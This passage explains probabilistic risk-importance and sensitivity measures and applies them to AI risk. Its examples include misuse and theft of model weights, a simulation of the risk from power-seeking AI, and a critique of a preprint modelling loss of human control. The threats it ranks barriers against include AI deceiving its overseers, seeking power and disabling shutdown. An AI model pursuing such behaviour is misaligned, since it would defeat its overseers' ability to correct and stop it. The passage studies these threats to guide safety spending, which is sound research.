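*Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) compares Fussell-Vesely importance with fractional contribution, which is the proportion of the risk that would disappear if the component never failed, or 1 − *R*₀ ÷ *R*. The two are almost equal for rare events but can differ widely for likely ones. If two independent pathways to a harm each have a probability of 0.6, the total probability of the harm is 0.84. Each pathway has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.71 but a fractional contribution of only 0.29, because the other pathway would still cause the harm 60% of the time. An analyst who wants to know how much blocking a pathway would reduce the risk needs the fractional contribution.

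### Risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two more measures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They wanted to assess the importance of a reactor's safety functions and of its containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident. In the usual ratio form, the measures are

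risk achievement worth = *R*₁ ÷ *R*

and

risk reduction worth = *R* ÷ *R*₀.

Risk achievement worth is how many times larger the risk would be if the component always failed. Risk reduction worth is how many times smaller it would be if the component never failed. For the filter, the two values are 0.208 ÷ 0.028 = 7.4 and 0.028 ÷ 0.008 = 3.5. A value of 1 means the change would not affect the risk.

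| Component | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | | | | |
| Attempt | 0.05 | 0.71 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Filter | 0.20 | 0.71 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Monitoring | 0.04 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| **Theft** | | | | |
| Theft of weights | 0.80 | 0.29 | 29.3 | 1.4 |
| Successful use | 0.01 | 0.29 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The three misuse components tie for first on Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth, while theft comes first on Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth. The exact calculation also gives theft a risk achievement worth of about 29, so this result doesn't come from adding the pathways together.

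Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth agree because one determines the other. If a component never failed, the total would lose the share that passes through it, so *R*₀ = *R* × (1 − Fussell-Vesely importance). Dividing *R* by this gives

risk reduction worth = 1 ÷ (1 − Fussell-Vesely importance),

a relation that Laitonen and Niemelä (2014) use in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*. For the filter, it gives 1 ÷ (1 − 0.714) = 3.5. Reporting both measures therefore adds no information about the order.

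In a model like this one, a component's probability, its Birnbaum importance and the present total are enough to calculate all the other scores. Laitonen and Niemelä, of Finland's nuclear safety authority, compare two pairs of measures for describing a component: risk achievement worth with Fussell-Vesely importance, and Birnbaum importance with failure probability. They were interested in what happens after a high-ranking component receives more maintenance and becomes more reliable, because the improvement changes the scores.

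This can be confusing, as the AI example shows. If the developer halves the filter's failure probability to 0.05, the total falls to 0.018 and the risk achievement worth of theft rises from 29 to 45. The score rises because the total is its denominator, even though the weights are as secure as before and theft would do no more damage. The Birnbaum importance of theft remains 0.8, so a developer tracking security over several years would find it easier to interpret. A pathway missing from the model also inflates these ratios, because it makes the present total too small.

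### What to improve and what to maintain

Vesely and colleagues recommend risk reduction worth for choosing which features to improve, and risk achievement worth for choosing which features most need maintenance and reliability checks. In *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, Vesely and Davis (1985) extend these measures to human actions and suggest using them to plan inspections and upgrades to existing plants.

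Judged by risk reduction worth, the developer in the example should look first at the misuse pathway. A perfect filter, perfect monitoring, or preventing every attempt at misuse would each reduce the risk by 71%, while perfect security for the weights would reduce it by 29%. These figures are upper limits, since no real control is perfect.

Risk achievement worth leads to a different priority. The model's weights are already well protected, so more protection would reduce the risk only slightly, but a lapse could increase it greatly. If theft became certain, the total would rise from 0.028 to 0.820. That may be unrealistic, but even a rise in the probability of theft from 1% to 10% would more than triple the total, to 0.100. The developer should therefore keep checking who has access to the weights and whether the security systems still work, even if it spends its budget for new controls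 elsewhere.

Subtracting the totals instead of dividing them makes the contrast clearer. For theft, the total could fall by at most 0.008 or rise by as much as 0.792. These add up to its Birnbaum importance of 0.8, so almost all of that score comes from the possible rise. For monitoring, the possible fall and rise are both 0.020. Birnbaum importance combines the benefit of improving a component with the damage from losing it, so a high score alone is not a reason to invest in improvements.

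A barrier with a low risk achievement worth may still be needed. Monitoring scores 1.7 because it already misses half of the criminals who reach it, so removing it would increase risk less than removing the filter. If the developer improved monitoring until it missed only 10%, its score would rise to 4.0. The measure also scores external events in the same way as barriers. Successful use of stolen weights scores 1.1 because thieves are already likely to succeed, but the developer has nothing there to maintain.

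Because the measures have different uses, analysts often report more than one. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000) told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that analysts usually used Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth, and occasionally Birnbaum importance. Some plant operators set cut-off values for these measures, but the committee noted that nobody knew how the cut-offs related to the risk of an accident. It called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" and wanted the experts who classify a plant's parts to also see the results of alternative methods.

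### Groups of components

All the scores above come from changing one component at a time. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) point out in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* that these scores have no simple relationship to the importance of a group of components.

Suppose a budget cut removes both the filter and the monitoring. Losing only the filter would raise the total by 0.180, and losing only the monitoring would raise it by 0.020, a sum of 0.200. But losing both would raise it by 0.380, because each stops some of the attacks that the other misses. The pair's risk achievement worth is 14.6, which an analyst can't get by adding or multiplying the filter's score of 7.4 and the monitoring's score of 1.7.

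By contrast, a group's Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that comes from pathways including at least one of its members. The filter and monitoring each score 0.71, and the pair also scores 0.71, because both are on the same pathway. A group containing the filter and the theft of weights would score 1, because every pathway includes one of them. The advisory committee raised the concern that a group can be significant even if none of its members is. A decision that affects several controls therefore needs a separate calculation for the group.

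### Why proportional effect cannot rank a single chain

The three misuse components tie on Fussell-Vesely importance whatever probabilities an analyst gives them. Suppose the risk is a single chain of *n* factors:

*R* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ.

Multiply any one factor, *x*ᵢ, by a number *k*, and leave the others unchanged. The new risk is

*x*₁ × … × (*k* × *x*ᵢ) × … × *x*ₙ = *k* × *R*.

The result is the same whichever factor changes. With *k* = ½, halving any step in a chain halves the total, as shown earlier. This also holds for factors that aren't probabilities. In the yearly risk equation of Murray and colleagues, halving the number of criminal groups lowers the risk as much as halving the damage per success.

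In a single chain, every component has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, because all the risk depends on it. Risk reduction worth is undefined, because the formula divides by the risk that remains when a component never fails, which is zero. With several pathways, proportional effect can rank the pathways but not components that appear only on the same pathway. For example, halving any misuse component lowers the total from 0.028 to 0.018 (36%), and halving either theft component lowers it to 0.024 (14%).

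Birnbaum importance ranks the components of a chain, but the ranking is little help in deciding where to spend money. Like the five-point score, it always puts the least likely event first. Using it to choose improvements assumes that removing one percentage point of failure probability is equally hard for every component, so that going from 2% to 1% costs the same as going from 50% to 49%. Using proportional effect assumes instead that halving the probability is equally hard for every component, and neither assumption comes from the risk model.

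The analyst therefore also has to estimate how much each component's probability can realistically change. Rausand's credible improvement potential uses the best available component in the calculation instead of a perfect one. In a model like this one, the resulting fall in risk is the component's Birnbaum importance multiplied by the achievable change in its probability. Dividing that fall by the cost in millions of dollars gives the risk reduction per million dollars. The changes and costs below are invented.

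| Control | Change in probability | Fall in total risk | Cost | Fall per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for new accounts | Attempt: 0.40 to 0.30 | 0.005 | $2 million | 0.0025 |
| Better filter | Filter fails: 0.10 to 0.04 | 0.012 | $4 million | 0.0030 |
| More monitoring staff | Monitoring misses: 0.50 to 0.25 | 0.010 | $2 million | 0.0050 |
| Stronger security for the weights | Theft: 0.01 to 0.005 | 0.004 | $8 million | 0.0005 |

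The better filter gives the largest reduction, but monitoring gives the most per dollar, even though it ranks next to last on both Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth. Different costs could change the order by reduction per dollar without changing any importance score. For example, the better filter would come first if it cost $2 million.

The advisory committee preferred a similar approach for nuclear plants, calculating how each option would affect the risk of an accident. It saw importance measures as a substitute when that calculation is difficult, such as when deciding which parts of a plant should have special requirements whose effects nobody has quantified. An AI developer faces a similar problem when it decides how often to audit each safeguard. It may have no estimate of how much an audit lowers the chance of failure, but it can still use risk achievement worth to identify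 the safeguards whose failure would raise the risk most.

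## Sensitivity analysis and what it reveals

The importance measures above are calculated as if every probability were known exactly. An analyst usually has only a range for each one, and the component that contributes most to the total risk may not contribute most to the uncertainty in that total.

In the example of the developer whose AI model criminals could misuse or steal, the total risk was 0.028. Suppose the developer has tested its filter thoroughly and is confident that it fails between 8% and 12% of the time. As far as the developer knows, nobody has tried to steal the weights, so its experts can only put the probability of theft somewhere between 0.001 and 0.05. Varying the filter's failure probability across its range changes the total from 0.024 to 0.032, a difference of 0.008. Varying the probability of theft changes the total from about 0.021 to 0.060, a difference of about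 0.039. Most of the uncertainty in the total therefore comes from uncertainty about the probability of theft, although the theft pathway supplies only 29% of the estimate.

The uncertainty about theft can also reverse the earlier ranking of the theft and misuse pathways. If the probability of theft is above 0.025, the theft pathway carries more risk than the misuse pathway.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of analysis that researchers often confuse. An uncertainty analysis, such as a Monte Carlo simulation, estimates how widely a model's result could vary. A sensitivity analysis estimates how much of that variation comes from each input. The paper reviews 280 papers found by searching for sensitivity analyses, 24 of which contain only an uncertainty analysis.

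### Varying one input at a time

The simplest method is to set every input to its best estimate, move one input to the bottom and then the top of its range, and record the total each time. The analyst then returns that input to its best estimate and moves the next one. For each input,

swing = *R*(input at its highest value) − *R*(input at its lowest value).

In a model like this one, the swing is the component's Birnbaum importance multiplied by the width of its range. For theft, that is 0.8 × 0.049 = 0.039. The table adds invented ranges for the other three components.

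| Component | Range | Lowest total | Highest total | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.060 | 0.039 |
| Attempt | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Filter fails | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Monitoring misses | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| Successful use | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.003 |

A tornado diagram displays these results as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, so the chart narrows towards the bottom. Readers need to check how far the analyst moved each input. Some analysts move every input by the same percentage. All the components on one pathway then get bars of the same length, as they do when each input is halved, and the diagram doesn't show which numbers are uncertain.

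Varying one input at a time also misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Successful use of stolen weights has the shortest bar because the analyst tested it with theft at 0.01. With theft at 0.05, the same range of 0.60 to 0.90 would produce a swing of 0.015, larger than for any other input except theft. The highest total in the diagram is 0.060, which understates the worst case, because the total would be 0.078 if all five inputs were at the top of their ranges.

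Saltelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with varying one input at a time, using a geometric argument from an earlier paper, *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. With three inputs, all the possible combinations form a cube whose centre is the set of best estimates. Moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies within the ball that just fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube. The equivalent share is 16% with five inputs and 0.25% with ten, so an analysis of ten inputs leaves nearly all the possible combinations unexplored.

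Varying one input at a time does no harm if the model is linear, because each input then has the same effect whatever the values of the others. But risk models multiply probabilities along a pathway, so they are not linear in all their inputs together. In a review by Saltelli and colleagues, 42% of the sensitivity analyses they could classify varied one input at a time, while only 7% of the papers reviewed had a clearly linear model.

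Varying one input at a time may remain popular for several reasons. The results are easy to interpret, since any change must come from the one input that moved. Analysts also feel comfortable near their best estimates. And varying all the inputs together may produce an inconveniently wide range of results, which tempts some analysts to narrow the input ranges until the answer looks more useful. This temptation may be stronger in AI risk, where the ranges often come from judgement and there are few data to contradict a narrow one.

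### Variance-based indices

Variance-based methods vary all the inputs together. They are also called Sobol methods, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Variance measures how widely a set of results is spread, as the average squared distance from their mean. An input's first-order index is

*S*ᵢ = variance of the average *R* for each value of *x*ᵢ ÷ variance of *R*.

To estimate an input's first-order sensitivity index, an analyst runs a Monte Carlo simulation, groups runs that have nearly the same value of that input, and averages the total risk within each group. If these averages differ greatly, the input has a strong effect. The index is the variance of the averages divided by the variance of the total risk across all runs. It is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if the analyst learned the input's true value.

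An input's total-order index also includes its interactions with other inputs. It is the fraction of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of every other input. A large gap between the first-order and total-order indices means that the input acts mainly in combination with others.

The indices below assume that the five inputs are independent and that every value in a range is equally likely.

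| Component | Share of risk (Fussell-Vesely) | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | 0.29 | 84% | 85% |
| Attempt | 0.71 | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Filter fails | 0.71 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Successful use | 0.29 | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Monitoring misses | 0.71 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Theft causes most of the variance. Successful use rises from last in the tornado diagram to third on the total-order index, because the simulation includes cases where theft is likely, and in those cases the thieves' ability to use the weights matters more. According to Saltelli and colleagues, an analyst can use such results to decide which inputs to collect more information on (those that score highest) and which to fix at a single value to simplify the model (those that score lowest). Fixing the monitoring figure here would have almost no effect on the spread. Monitoring would still be important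 as a barrier, since 71% of the estimated risk depends on it.

The indices depend on the shape of each input's distribution as well as its range. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average probability of theft is 0.0255, well above the best estimate of 0.01, and the average total rises to 0.039. An analyst might instead think that the probability of theft is as likely to be between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.005 and 0.05. This gives more weight to small values and lowers the average total to 0.029. Theft still accounts for 84% of the variance, so its rank doesn't change here, but the choice of distribution could change the ranking in another model.

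The method also needs many runs of the simulation, and if two inputs are correlated, the first-order index for each includes some of the other's effect. Variance gives equal weight to results equally far above and below the average, but people who worry about catastrophes care mostly about the high results.

### Borgonovo's delta

Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions of results instead of their variances. It measures how much the distribution of total risk changes, on average, when the analyst learns the value of one input:

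*δ*ᵢ = ½ × average over *x*ᵢ of ∫ |*f*(*r*) − *f*(*r* given *x*ᵢ)| d*r*.

Here *f*(*r*) is the distribution of the total before the analyst learns the value of input *x*ᵢ, and *f*(*r* given *x*ᵢ) is the distribution afterwards. The integral adds up the gaps between the two curves. Delta is 0 if learning that value would not change the distribution, and it can't exceed 1.

Suppose the developer doesn't know whether it faces an established criminal group or a new one, and considers both equally likely. If the group is established, the total risk is 0.03. If it is new, the total is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.05. The average is 0.03 in both cases, so the type of group has a first-order index of zero. Learning the type would still tell the developer a good deal, because it would either establish that the total is 0.03 or rule that value out.

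| Total risk | Before learning | Established group | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

For the established group, the gaps between the probabilities before and after are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, which add up to 1, and half of this is 0.5. The new group gives the same result, so delta is 0.5. A total-order index would also detect the effect in this example. Delta's more distinctive advantage is that it stays the same if the analyst expresses total risk on a logarithmic scale, as people often do with catastrophic risks, whereas variance-based indices can change.

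*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the sensitivity measure delta to find which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty in nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Delta requires estimating whole distributions, which takes more runs than estimating averages. With few runs, even an irrelevant input can get a positive score, because two sets of random results never match exactly. The scores also don't add up to 1, and a high score doesn't show whether a larger value of the input raises or lowers the risk.

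### Shapley attribution

Shapley attribution divides a change in risk among the factors that caused it, such as the increase when attackers start using AI. In game theory, the same method divides a group's winnings among the players. An analyst starts with every factor at its value without AI and switches the factors one by one to their values with AI, recording how much the risk changes at each switch. The analyst repeats this for every possible order and averages each factor's results:

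*φ*ᵢ = average over all orders of [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

where *S* is the set of factors already switched when the turn of factor *i* comes, and *f* is the risk with those factors switched.

Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their probability of success, while the number of attempts per attacker and the damage per success stay the same. The risk rises from 1 unit to 8. If the analyst changes the number of attackers first, that adds 1 unit, and changing the probability of success then adds 6. If the analyst changes the probability of success first, that adds 3 units, and changing the number of attackers then adds 4. Averaging the two orders attributes 2.5 units (36% of the increase) to the number of attackers and 4.5 units (64%) to the probability of success.

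For a risk that is a product of factors, taking logarithms removes the dependence on order. Let *b*ⱼ be the value of factor *j* without AI and *u*ⱼ its value with AI. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so with the factors in *S* switched,

*f*(*S*) = sum of ln *u*ⱼ for the factors in *S* + sum of ln *b*ⱼ for the others.

Switching factor *i* replaces ln *b*ᵢ with ln *u*ᵢ and leaves every other term unchanged. The difference is therefore

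*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*) = ln *u*ᵢ − ln *b*ᵢ = ln(*u*ᵢ ÷ *b*ᵢ).

This is the same whatever *S* contains, so averaging over all the orders gives the same number:

*φ*ᵢ = ln(*u*ᵢ ÷ *b*ᵢ).

In the example, the number of attackers scores ln 2, the probability of success scores ln 4, and attempts and damage each score ln 1, which is zero. The total is ln 8, so the number of attackers accounts for one third of the increase and the probability of success for two thirds. For the fraud example in an earlier section, the same formula attributes 60% of the increase to more attempts per group, 16% each to the number of groups and the success rate, and 8% to the damage per success.

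Splitting a factor into smaller steps distorts Birnbaum importance but not these shares. If the quadrupled probability of success is split into two steps whose probabilities each doubled, each step gets one third of the increase, so together they still get two thirds.

Murray and colleagues use the logarithmic version. Some of their factors fall when attackers use AI and therefore have negative scores, so the paper divides each score by the sum of all the scores' absolute values. If attempts double and the probability of success halves, the scores become +50% and −50%, although the total risk has not changed. The percentages describe how much each factor moved relative to the others, but they don't show whether the total risk went up.

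The shortcut works only when the model is a single product. A model that adds several pathways together, such as the one with misuse and theft, has a sum inside the logarithm, so the analyst still has to average over all the orders. Shapley attribution also only divides the difference between two particular estimates among the factors. It doesn't measure how uncertain either estimate is, so a factor credited with two thirds of the increase could be well measured or a guess.

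### When to measure before acting

If an uncertain input could change a decision, measuring that input may be worthwhile before paying for a control. The value of information is the expected benefit of deciding after the measurement minus the expected benefit of deciding now.

Suppose a serious attack would cause $1 billion of damage, and the developer can halve the probability of theft for $8 million. The experts think there is an 80% chance that the probability of theft is 0.001 and a 20% chance that it is 0.05. At 0.05, the control would prevent 0.8 × 0.025 × $1 billion = $20 million of expected damage. At 0.001, it would prevent only $0.4 million. The average is 0.2 × $20 million + 0.8 × $0.4 million = $4.3 million, which is less than the control's $8 million cost, so without further information the developer would not buy it.

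Suppose a security audit could reveal which probability is right. If it is 0.05, the developer would buy the control and gain $12 million after paying for it. If it is 0.001, the developer would not buy it and would gain nothing. The audit is therefore worth 0.2 × $12 million = $2.4 million. An audit that detected the high probability 90% of the time but also raised a false alarm in 10% of the other cases would be worth about $1.6 million.

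By contrast, measuring the present filter's failure probability more precisely would not change the decision about whether to replace it. The better filter in the earlier list of controls costs $4 million and cuts the failure probability by 60%. It would prevent $9.6 million of expected damage if the present probability is 0.08 and $14.4 million if it is 0.12, so the developer should buy it either way.

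A high sensitivity index is a reason to consider measuring an input, but the measurement is worth making only if some possible result would change what the developer does.

### A simulation of Carlsmith's steps

An essay on Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI shows both the appeal of these methods and how easily people can misread their results. Its author is the health economist Alex Bates, who writes as Froolow. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave it a third prize in a 2023 contest but noted that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

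Bates kept a six-step chain but changed some of the steps. He assumed that advanced AI would be invented, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause by deliberately telling an AI system to wipe out humanity. He then surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. In each of 5,000 simulations, he picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. He gave 1.6% as his best single figure, compared with 18.7% from multiplying a typical answer for each step.

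The results have this shape because one low probability makes the whole product small, and a high one elsewhere can't compensate, since no probability exceeds 1. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a final step at 100% doesn't change the result.

To find out which inputs drove the result, Bates compared the simulations with totals below 3% to those with totals above 35%. Answers about whether people would have strong incentives to build such systems were similar in both groups, so learning more about incentives would do little to show which group is closer to the truth. The groups differed most on whether a catastrophe would happen without anyone ordering it and whether an AI system that seeks power could go on to disempower nearly everyone. Bates considered the ability to contain such a system the most useful subject for research. A low probability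 that the catastrophe would happen without anyone ordering it is less reassuring than it looks, because it means that people are likely to order it themselves.

These steps stood out because the respondents disagreed about them, so a different group of people could produce a different ranking. The self-described experts thought attempts to stop a misbehaving AI would fail about three times in four, while the other respondents thought they would fail about half the time.

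Several readers objected to the 1.6% figure, which is a geometric mean of the odds and so gives a lot of weight to totals near zero. One reader pointed out that 7.6% of the simulations had totals above 35%. These alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7% to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%. The ordinary average of the simulations was about 9.7%. When a simulation draws each step independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so simulating the uncertainty doesn't lower the expected risk. It shows how opinion is spread around that average, which is useful but much less surprising than a lower risk would be.

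Another objection was that a person who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the rest. Suppose one person puts each of six steps at 10% and another puts each at 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. But if a simulation mixes their answers step by step, the average falls to 2.6%, because most draws include at least one low answer. When Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing all the inputs for a simulation run from the same expert.

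The 1.6% figure also depended on a few extreme answers. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step raised it to about 7%. Bates accepted this as an important limitation, though he noted that low totals remained more common than high ones.

He later also changed the structure of the model. In Carlsmith's chain, the order of events over time doesn't matter. In the new version, an AI catastrophe had to happen before researchers fully solved the problem of controlling AI and before some other disaster struck. This lowered the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%. An analyst who varied only the probabilities in the original chain would have missed this effect, because the chain had no input for timing.

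## Ranking the barriers against loss of control over AI

Carlsmith and Bates each treated the risk from power-seeking AI as a single chain of events. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* describes six parallel pathways to a loss of control and puts barriers on each, so an analyst can compare the barriers. The paper appeared on Preprints.org in June 2026 without peer review. It estimates the probability of losing control by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. Among the barriers it tests, techniques for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions have the largest effect. But it tests fewer than half of the barriers in its model, and one group it leaves out would have ranked higher.

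### How the model reaches 12.8%

The model is a bow-tie diagram whose top event is "loss of human control over advanced AI with autonomous strategic agency". On the left are six threats:

- an AI system rapidly improves itself
- it seeks power and resources
- it behaves well while people are watching so that it can pursue other goals later (deceptive alignment)
- its values become impossible to correct (value lock-in)
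- it disables its off switch
- people use an obedient AI system as a weapon

Each threat has a base rate, which is its probability before any barrier acts. The probability of a pathway is the base rate multiplied by each barrier's probability of failure on demand. For deception, this is 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027. The modellers add the probabilities of the six pathways to get the total.

Some of the barriers are more like research programmes than devices. Scalable alignment means training methods that should keep working as AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Corrigibility training teaches a system to accept correction, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Compute controls limit the computing power available for training, for example by restricting chip exports.

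The table gives the modellers' best estimates. The last column is arithmetic from those estimates and does not appear in the preprint.

| Threat | Base rate | Barriers and their failure probabilities | Pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 0.15 | Sandboxing 0.60, compute controls 0.40, scalable alignment 0.45 | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | Red-team tests and audits 0.50, international governance 0.55, compute controls 0.40 | 2.0% |
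| Deception | 0.20 | Corrigibility training 0.60, interpretability and monitoring 0.50, scalable alignment 0.45 | 2.7% |
| Value lock-in | 0.12 | Oversight protocols 0.55, interpretability and monitoring 0.50, scalable alignment 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65, redundant kill switches 0.60, compute controls 0.40 | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | Access control and licensing 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 2.5% |

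The pathways add up to 12.4%. The published figure is slightly higher because the modellers replaced each estimate with a triangular distribution, which has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and sampled from these 1,000 times. Four of the base rates have ranges that extend further above the best estimate than below it. For example, deception runs from 0.15 to 0.30 around a best estimate of 0.20. Using the average of every range gives 12.9%, so the published inputs roughly reproduce the published result.

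Misuse has the lowest base rate but the second most likely pathway, because it has two barriers while every other threat has three. If the modellers had added a third barrier with a failure probability of 0.50, the misuse pathway would have fallen to 1.2% and ranked last, even though the facts about misuse would be the same.

### What the sensitivity analysis found

The modellers varied one group of inputs at a time across its full range and displayed the results in a tornado diagram.

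The six base rates had the largest effect on the total, moving it between about 8.2% and 17.9%. Scalable alignment had the next largest, moving the total between about 11.5% and 14.1%, or by about 10.5% of its value in each direction. International governance and shutdown mechanisms each moved the total by 5% to 6% of its value, and access control moved it by about 4%.

A base rate isn't a control, so a government or developer can't work out what to do from its place at the top of the diagram. The preprint accurately describes the low setting as the result of "stronger assumptions". The total falls to 8.2% because the analyst has become more optimistic, and nobody has made anything safer. The result is a reason to look for better evidence about how often these threats would arise.

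Such evidence is weak at present. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, and argues that better evidence would help regulators divide limited resources among different AI risks. The review's findings suggest that a table of six precise base rates is premature, though it doesn't supply replacements.

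The base rates also came first partly because the modellers varied six of them at once, while the other groups contained one to three barriers each. Varying a single base rate across its range changes the total by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the base rate, while varying scalable alignment changes it by 2.6 points. If all the barriers on the left of the diagram vary at once, as the base rates did, the total runs from 6.6% to 20.8%, a wider span than the base rates produced. These figures are also calculated from the published inputs. The sensitivity analysis is therefore not good evidence that the frequency of the threats matters more than the quality of the barriers.

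### The controls left out of the ranking

The left side of the diagram has 17 barrier entries, some of which are the same control on different pathways. The modellers tested eight of them and left out compute controls, interpretability and monitoring, red-team tests, corrigibility training, sandboxing and oversight protocols.

The same method works for the missing controls. Compute controls have a failure probability of 0.40 (range 0.30 to 0.50). Moving to either end of that range changes the risk from each pathway that includes them by a quarter. Those pathways (self-improvement, power-seeking and subverted shutdown) add up to 5.78 percentage points, so the change is 1.45 points, or 11.6% of the total. Compute controls therefore have a larger effect than scalable alignment, which the preprint ranks first among the controls.

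The next table applies the same calculation to every control on the left side, treating each as its own group. The last column gives each control's Fussell-Vesely importance, which is the share of the total risk that comes from scenarios in which that control fails.

| Control | Pathways | Change in total, as a share of its value | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute controls | 3 | 11.6% | 46% |
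| Scalable alignment | 3 | 10.4% | 47% |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 2 | 6.7% | 34% |
| International governance | 2 | 6.5% | 36% |
| Access control and licensing | 1 | 4.4% | 20% |
| Corrigibility training | 1 | 3.6% | 22% |
| Red-team tests and audits | 1 | 3.2% | 16% |
| Redundant kill switches | 1 | 2.9% | 18% |
| Hardware failsafe | 1 | 2.7% | 18% |
| Sandboxing | 1 | 2.2% | 13% |
| Oversight protocols | 1 | 2.2% | 12% |

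(Scalable alignment scores 10.4% here and 10.5% in the preprint because the starting total is 12.4% instead of the simulation's average.)

The controls on three pathways all score higher than the controls on two, which score higher than the controls on one. The ranking therefore largely reflects how many pathways in the diagram the modellers put each control on. That number could be informative if they had good reasons for each placement, because a control that works against several threats is worth more, other things being equal, than one that works against a single threat. But the preprint doesn't explain why compute controls would hinder an AI system from disabling its off switch and not from deceiving its overseers.

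The choice of groups also affected access control, which came last in the published ranking. It was the only entry in its group and was compared with groups of two and three. Among the 17 individual entries, it ranks second, behind scalable alignment on the deception pathway. The grouping helped shutdown mechanisms, because the modellers combined two different controls, the hardware failsafe and the kill switches. A fairer procedure would group every appearance of the same control, keep different controls separate, and test all of them.

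The modellers recommend strengthening scalable alignment and international governance, treaties on compute controls, and investment in red-team testing and corrigibility training. They tested only the first two. Their own inputs would have supported the advice on compute controls better than the advice on governance.

### How the layout of the diagram affects the result

A barrier's rank depends heavily on the layout of the model, as the kill switches show. In the model, they help only against an AI system that subverts its shutdown mechanisms, but a working kill switch would presumably also help against a system that was seeking power or improving itself. If an analyst adds redundant kill switches, with the same failure probability of 0.60, to the other four pathways on which the AI system itself is the threat, the total falls to 9.3%, and varying that probability over its range changes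 the total by 12.2% of its value. The kill switches then rise from eighth place to first, ahead of compute controls at 11.6%, even though there is no new evidence about how well they work.

The same example shows a problem with the list of threats. "Subverted shutdown" is the failure of a control, but the model treats it as a threat with its own base rate and includes kill switches as a barrier against it. Treating shutdown as a barrier against the other threats would be more natural.

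The threats also overlap. The modellers assume that they are mutually exclusive, which would justify adding the pathways' probabilities, but a single AI system could deceive its developers, acquire resources and disable its off switch during one takeover. Carlsmith treated similar events as steps in one chain. The six published base rates also add up to 1.28 at the top of their ranges, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 1. The assumption has little effect on the total, because the pathways are unlikely with the barriers in place. If they were independent, the total would be 11.8% rather than 12.4%. The effect on the ranking is harder to estimate, because controls on different lines of the diagram may be acting on the same event.

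Malicious misuse fits loss of control least well, because a person who orders an obedient AI system to attack someone has not lost control of it, although the attack could be catastrophic. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* recommends analyzing misuse separately from risks that originate in the AI system. Removing the misuse pathway, the only one with access control, would lower the total from 12.4% to 10.0% and cut the effect of international governance from 6.5% to 3.6% of the total.

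### Where the failure probabilities come from

Every barrier in the model has a range exactly 20 percentage points wide, with the best estimate in the middle. The best estimates on the left side all lie between 0.40 and 0.65. Experts would probably be less uncertain about a hardware failsafe, which engineers can test today, than about an international treaty that doesn't exist yet.

Using ranges of equal width also raises the ranking of the barriers that the modellers already consider most reliable. A change of 0.10 is a quarter of compute controls' failure probability of 0.40, but less than a sixth of the hardware failsafe's 0.65. This explains why compute controls rank ahead of scalable alignment, even though the shares of risk that pass through them are almost equal, at 46.5% and 46.6%. The preprint therefore omitted a control about as important as the one it ranked highest, but the inputs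 are too rough to show which of the two deserves more money.

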